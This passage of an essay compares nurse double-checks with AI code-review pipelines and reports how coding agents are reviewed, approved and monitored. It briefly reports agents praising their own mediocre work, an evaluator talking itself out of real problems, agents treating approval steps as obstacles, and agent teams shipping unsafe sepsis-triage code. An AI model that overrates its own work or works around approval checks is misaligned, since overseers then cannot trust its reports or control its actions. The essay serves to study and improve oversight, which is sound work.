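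*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) had a clearer result. Double-checks caught more of the errors planted in a simulated case than single checks did. According to the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the second nurse helped more with a wrong vial than with a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight.

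That difference makes sense if finding the two errors takes different kinds of work. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. A nurse can find a wrong vial this way. But if the prescription gives the wrong dose, the label will match it, and finding the error takes critical thinking. Reviewers of code and documents have the same difficulty when the work matches a mistaken request.

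Even the trial doesn't show whether independence helps, because it compared two nurses with one. To test that, researchers would have to give every dose a second check and vary only whether the second nurse had heard the first one's conclusion.

What the second nurse is asked to check may matter more. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* summarises a simulation in which second nurses using a checklist caught 15% of cases where the medicine was for a different patient. They caught 80% when the checklist also prompted them to verify the patient's identity.

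A second person can check the step that contains an error and still miss it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that had occurred by the time of the double-check and could still have been stopped, but all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, or the lack of a second nurse. They also note that each nurse may rely on the other to be careful, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. They recommend requiring independent checks mainly in higher-risk situations and giving nurses time to do them properly.

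Each double-check in the children's hospital took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses, so time is a serious constraint. A hospital that required fewer double-checks would have time to make more of them independent. That seems sensible, but the argument for it still rests more on principle than on trials, as do the arguments for separating auditors from advisers and validators from model builders.

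## How AI pipelines separate writer and reviewer, and how far they should

Coding agents produce changes faster than people can read them, so many software teams now have agents do some of the checking too. In a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review code that those agents had written. The survey was taken by 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished it (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

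The 47% is a share of respondents, not of code. It may include both teams whose agents review a patch in the session that produced it and teams that start a fresh copy of the agent for the review. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it into the shared code. But 58% said they understood the intent of such code, though not every detail, and only 14% said their organisation had clear review standards that it applied consistently.

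Other figures suggest that agent review is common. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites GitHub's report that more than one in five reviews on its platform involves an agent. It also cites a study by the analytics company Faros AI, in which the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3% as teams used more AI. Osmani warns that Faros and CodeRabbit both sell products in this market.

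### Claude Code's review pipeline

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes how the team that builds Claude Code checks its changes, about 90% of which Claude writes. Before anyone opens a pull request (a proposed change), Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the changed lines in a fresh context. On every pull request, several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each reported bug. Another pass looks for security problems, and an open finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier assesses the risk to decide whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, though changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

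Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%. The average change was safer by this measure, but the team could still have had about as many failures as before. For example, if it reverted 5% of 1,000 changes in June and 3% of 2,000 in September, the number of reverts would have risen from 50 to 60.

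Nobody can tell from these figures how much the review in a fresh context contributed. The team changed its process as it went, the models writing the code may have improved, and no comparable group of changes skipped the new checks. Reverts are also an incomplete count of faults, because the team can switch off a faulty feature or repair it with another change. Users may have had less time to find faults in September's changes.

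More review isn't always better. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, with a reviewer spending most of its effort on code that predated the change. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink.

The votes can remove a false alarm that only one agent supports, but they can't reveal a bug that no agent reported. The developer paddo (2026) points out in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that every reviewer in the pipeline is Claude. They may therefore all miss the same bug.

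In five weeks of personal logs, paddo found 597 reviews by models from companies other than Anthropic. In 51 cases, one of these models reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. It found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed in 45 of the 51 cases, and a serious one in 29 of the 51 (57%). One bug counted a refund twice when the payment company didn't reply in time, and another let one user read another's files.

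The 57% almost certainly overstates how often Claude lets a serious bug through. The 51 reviews aren't a random sample, and they cover few changes. About ten changes contained all the serious bugs, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. New code arrived between some of the paired reviews, so Claude never had a chance to catch some of these bugs. Claude also worked at medium effort, and a small model extracted the counts from the reports. Above all, no further Claude session reviewed the same changes for comparison, so any additional review might have found some of the bugs.

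paddo's benchmark runs are better evidence of shared errors. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. But on another change, no model from any company passed.

### What other developers recommend

GitHub's terminal tool, Copilot CLI, has a critic called Rubber Duck that runs on a different model from the one doing the work. A GPT model reviews Claude's work, and since May 2026 Claude can also review a GPT model's work, according to GitHub (2026). When it introduced Rubber Duck, GitHub reported that adding a GPT-5.4 critic to Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult coding problems. The comparison did not include a second copy of Sonnet as the critic, so the gain could have come from having any review at all.

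Copilot's main agent usually decides when to consult Rubber Duck, and it also decides what to do with the feedback, according to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*. If the agent is wrongly confident in its plan, it could therefore skip the review or dismiss the feedback.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI built on the same underlying model as Codex, its coding agent, with additional training for review. The team accepted that it would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Anthropic instead designed its reviewer to find as many bugs as possible, according to O'Reilly.

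Separating the roles may not be enough. In an engineering post about agents that build whole applications, Anthropic reports that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, especially on design tasks, where no test can settle whether the work is good. A separate evaluator was also lenient, finding real problems but then persuading itself that they weren't serious and approving the work. An engineer had to compare its verdicts with their own and rewrite its instructions several times before its grades seemed reasonable. Anthropic recommends separation mainly because it is much easier to make a standalone evaluator sceptical than to make an author sceptical of its own work.

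Developers also use separate judges to approve an agent's actions in advance. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that an agent trained to finish a task tends to treat an approval step as an obstacle. According to the security company Backslash Security, Anthropic's approval classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's reasoning, which might otherwise sway its decision.

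### What to show the reviewer

These pipelines differ in how much they show the reviewer. The table adds one kind of material at a time.

| What the reviewer gets | What it helps catch | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The change only | Slips, contradictions and faulty logic | The reviewer guesses at the purpose and raises false alarms |
| Plus the specification | Missing features and departures from the request | The specification may contain the author's misreading |
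| Plus test results | Failures that are hard to see by reading | A pass looks like proof even if the tests repeat the author's mistake |
| Plus the author's explanation | False assumptions and checks the author admits skipping | The reviewer may adopt the author's reasoning |
| Plus the full transcript | Unread files, failed attempts and unsupported claims | The same, and important facts are hard to find in a long log |

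A reviewer that isn't shown the author's history can still see the rest of the project. Trębacz and colleagues report that when GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important bugs but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole project and the ability to run code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. The reviewer can learn from the other files how the change will behave without reading the author's arguments that it is correct.

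A reviewer needs the specification to notice that working code does the wrong thing, as in Farrag's example of the 60-second expiry. Song's trial was a poor test of this, because most of its planted errors didn't depend on the request. If the specification is a plan the author wrote after misreading the request, the code will match the plan and the reviewer will see no problem. In the follow-up to Huang and colleagues' work, an analyzer did much better when it worked out the request before seeing the assistant's attempts. Anthropic's training course *AI in the PR review loop* has the reviewer compare each change with a specification and a plan. It would be safer to include the user's own words as well.

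Test results are most useful when someone other than the author wrote the tests. Outside feedback helped Cuadron and Gupta's agents repair faulty work, but as Myers warned, an author's own tests can repeat the author's misunderstanding of the request. Anthropic advises users to ask for the command that was run and its output instead of a statement that the tests passed. An author can still choose a command that proves little, so the reviewer should be able to run its own tests. GitHub suggests having Rubber Duck examine new tests before the author runs them, while there is no passing result to reassure anyone.

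An author's explanation can both help and mislead a reviewer. Suppose a function doesn't check for a missing value, and the author explains that the code calling it already does. A reviewer who reads this first may never ask about the check. Panaversity's *Multi pass review architecture* uses a similar example to argue for a fresh reviewer, who will ask whether or not the author was right to leave the check out. But explanations can also suggest things to test, as one did in Luo and colleagues' trial.

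The full transcript can show what the author left out of the explanation. Smyth and colleagues needed logs to detect which files their agents hadn't read. But in Luo and colleagues' trial, the full log helped less than the author's messages alone. A program could extract particular facts from the transcript, such as which files the agent opened and which tests failed, and pass only those to the reviewer.

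Transcripts are also useful before a review. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a separate model that estimates how likely a coding agent's run is to succeed while the agent is still working. A low score can stop the run or make the agent try again. The finished code then goes to another reviewer, so the verdict doesn't depend only on the model that scored the run.

### One change in a staged review

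A team can hide the author's account until the reviewer has recorded a verdict and then show it, a procedure similar to the sequential unmasking that fingerprint examiners use.

Suppose a shop owner asks a coding agent to let customers cancel an order within 30 minutes of paying and get one full refund, unless the order has shipped. The agent writes the change, and its tests pass.

A fresh reviewer first gets only the owner's request and lists what it would test. The list includes cancelling an order after 29 minutes and after 31, cancelling one that has shipped, and cancelling when the payment company doesn't reply in time. The author's choices can't influence this list because the reviewer makes it before seeing the code.

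The reviewer then gets the change, the rest of the project and the tests. None of the author's tests covers a late reply, so the reviewer writes a test for it. In that test, the code sends the refund again, and the customer gets the money twice. The reviewer also can't find a check for shipped orders. It rejects the change and reports both problems. The software saves the verdict where neither agent can alter it.

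Now the reviewer reads the author's account. The author reports that it didn't test late replies, because the payment company's test system was down. It says shipped orders need no check, because shipping moves them to a list that the cancellation code can't reach. It also mentions that it counts the 30 minutes from the bank's confirmation, which may come hours after the customer pays. The reviewer checks these statements and logs the results.

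| Issue | Before reading the account | After reading it | Reason logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double refund | Fault | Fault | The reviewer's test still fails |
| Shipped orders | Fault | Withdrawn | A new test shows that the software refuses to cancel a shipped order |
| Start of the 30 minutes | Not noticed | Question for the owner | "Paying" could mean either moment |

The reviewer withdraws its objection about shipped orders because a test supports the author's explanation. It shouldn't withdraw an objection just because the explanation sounds reasonable.

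The log would also let the team measure how such accounts influence reviewers. Suppose that over several months, reviewers withdraw 40 findings after reading the accounts, and 10 of these findings later prove to be real faults. The accounts would have removed 30 false alarms and 10 real findings, and the team could decide whether that was worthwhile. It could also count the faults that reviewers noticed only because of an account.

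Nobody appears to have tested this whole procedure with AI reviewers. The evidence for it comes from separate experiments on what reviewers see and from practice in other professions. The procedure also takes longer than a single review, so a team might use it for refunds but not for the colour of a button.

### The case against isolation

Separating agents can lose information. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) compares dividing a task between agents to a game of telephone. It is an account of a session with Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The argument is mainly about dividing the work of building something, which is riskier than adding a reviewer at the end. But a reviewer can also object to a sensible decision if they don't know the reason for it.

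Isolating the reviewer can therefore produce false alarms, and so can asking for a review. Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. An author that acts on all of them will add unnecessary code and tests for cases that can't occur. In paddo's logs, about one in four of the second models' findings were wrong.

Whether a finding is worth reporting depends on what a mistake would cost. Trębacz and colleagues express its expected value, with *p* as the probability that the finding is correct, as

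value = p × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a team would lose 120 minutes by missing a serious bug, checking a finding takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The finding is worth reporting if the probability that it is real is above about 21%. If the team would lose only 15 minutes by missing the problem, the probability must be above about 86%. A team can therefore ask a reviewer to report security faults even when it is doubtful about them, but to report minor faults only when it is nearly certain.

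A fresh reviewer also has to read the project from scratch. AI companies charge for the text a model reads, but they charge less for text it has recently read and stored. *Prompts to Pipelines* (MacDonald, 2026) reports that stored text cost a tenth of the normal rate for Claude Opus 4.7. Suppose the old session holds 150,000 tokens and a fresh reviewer needs 40,000. The first step of a review then costs as much as 15,000 full-price tokens in the old session and 40,000 in the new one.

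But a reviewer that opens files and runs tests takes many steps, and the model rereads its whole context at each one. Leaving out whatever the review itself adds, the costs after *k* steps are

- old session: 15,000 × k
- new session: 40,000 + 4,000 × (k − 1)

The old session costs less in total through the third step (45,000 against 48,000) but more from the fourth step on (60,000 against 52,000 at that step). So reusing a long session saves money on a quick question but may not on a thorough review.

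More elaborate separation takes more time and money. A review by Anthropic's Code Review, which uses several agents, takes about 20 minutes on average, according to the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. *Atlas expedition* (2026), an overview of review tools, puts the price at roughly $15 to $25 a review. When Xiang and colleagues added a second model, the cost more than doubled and the time nearly tripled, according to LeadDev's *Your AI coding agents might need an org chart*.

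In Anthropic's experiment with building whole applications, a planner, a writer and an evaluator together cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. They built a working game maker, while the single agent's game didn't respond to the player's input. The planner had also greatly expanded the task, so neither the better result nor the higher cost can be attributed to the evaluator alone. With a stronger model, the evaluator became unnecessary for tasks the model already did reliably, but it still helped with harder ones.

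### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Dividing work between agents can also leave each one responsible for only part of it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this by giving the same task to a single agent and a team of nine. In the team, a manager divided the task among eight coders, each with its own context.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both on the test set, which had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445, while the $1,000 limit allows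 treatment for only 14.

The single agents gave more weight to catching sepsis than the teams did. Programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than programs the model wrote alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Adding reviewers did not reliably close the safety gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a separate reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also tried telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. They got better results by making one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any file. The most reliable method combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

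The researchers thought that agents in teams took too little responsibility for the whole program. To test this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. They adjusted for these three behaviours and estimated how much of each improvement over the ordinary team remained. A single agent's advantage fell from 24.1 points to 3.9, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of it.

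| Compared with the ordinary team | More sepsis cases caught (points) | After adjustment | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The specification seems to have worked differently, by making the coders more cautious about their own parts.

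This is good evidence that a safety lead changes the result, but weaker evidence of why. In runs where an agent tested the whole program, the agents may have been more careful in other ways too. Sonnet also had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support its labels with quotes from the transcript. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the models were versions of Claude.

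The result suggests that a review pipeline should have one reviewer who examines the whole system and has the authority to block it, even if other reviewers look only at parts. If that reviewer also repairs the code, someone else should check the repairs, because the reviewer is now an author.

### Testing the reviewer on the pipeline's own output

A team also needs to know how well its reviewer works on the code it will actually receive. Khullar and colleagues showed that stored examples can hide self-attribution bias. Even when every review takes place in a new context, a team has good reason not to rely on stored examples, because a coding agent usually fixes the mistakes it notices before handing in its work. The mistakes that remain are likely to be especially hard for another copy of the same model to find.

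OpenAI's reviewer found a larger share of known bugs in human-written code than in code by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that one kind of code may be harder to check than the other. Whatever the cause, a team whose agents write most of the code should plan for the lower detection rate.

OpenAI also tracks how often authors change their code after a comment from the reviewer. They do so for 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on those written by people. This rate helps measure whether comments are useful, but not how many faults the reviewer misses. If a fault comes from an error that Codex and the reviewer share, the reviewer doesn't comment on it and the rate doesn't change.

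According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns each past incident into a test case and accepts a change to the reviewer only if the reviewer's score improves. The incidents are real mistakes from the pipeline the reviewer checks, but they include only mistakes that somebody noticed. Incidents alone also can't measure false alarms.

A fuller test would have people closely examine a random sample of the pipeline's changes, including ones the reviewer had approved. Measuring recall to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 faults, so if 5% of changes are faulty, people would have to examine about 2,000 changes. Testing with planted faults takes less work and can still show that a reviewer has suddenly got worse. The team could save the random sample for deciding how far to trust an approval, and repeat it when a new model starts writing the code.

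A review that finds no problems may mean little in any case. On ReviewBench, GitHub's public benchmark for AI code review, the top entry in October 2026 found 26% of the confirmed issues, with a precision of 87.8%. These figures come from a short note by Foma (2026), an AI agent that looked them up.

### A new context, a new model or a person

Starting a new session, changing the model and asking a person to review are separate decisions, though pipelines often combine them. UT Austin's *Cross model verification*, a set of course slides, recommends having the reviewer start from the finished work so that it doesn't inherit the author's diagnosis, using a different model to avoid shared blind spots, and asking for findings so that the reviewer doesn't simply approve. UT Austin's *Orchestration patterns* adds that a new context "is not automatically smarter".

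A new context is the easiest of these changes to justify as a default, because it takes little effort and the team can still supply any facts the reviewer needs. Changing the model is riskier. It may catch the author's false beliefs, but in Xiang and colleagues' trial, GPT-5.5 broke more of Claude's programs than it fixed. To find out which change helps, a team could have the author's model and another model each review the same work with and without the old conversation. If the second model also edits the code, the team won't know whether a worse result came from bad reviewing or bad repairs.

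A person isn't necessarily a better reviewer than a model. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, researchers swapped one routine permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer caught 89%. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and approving a command is quicker than reviewing a change, but the result still suggests that human approval isn't always a careful check. In the LeadDev survey, only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge a change's effect on the wider system.

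People still have to take responsibility and decide what they want. The Claude Code team always requires a person to approve certain changes, such as those to billing, and never counts an agent's approval as a person's. When LeadDev asked who was accountable for code that one agent had written, another had reviewed and an automated system had merged, 48% of respondents named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. In the shop example, another model might notice that "paying" is ambiguous, but only the owner can decide when the 30 minutes should start.
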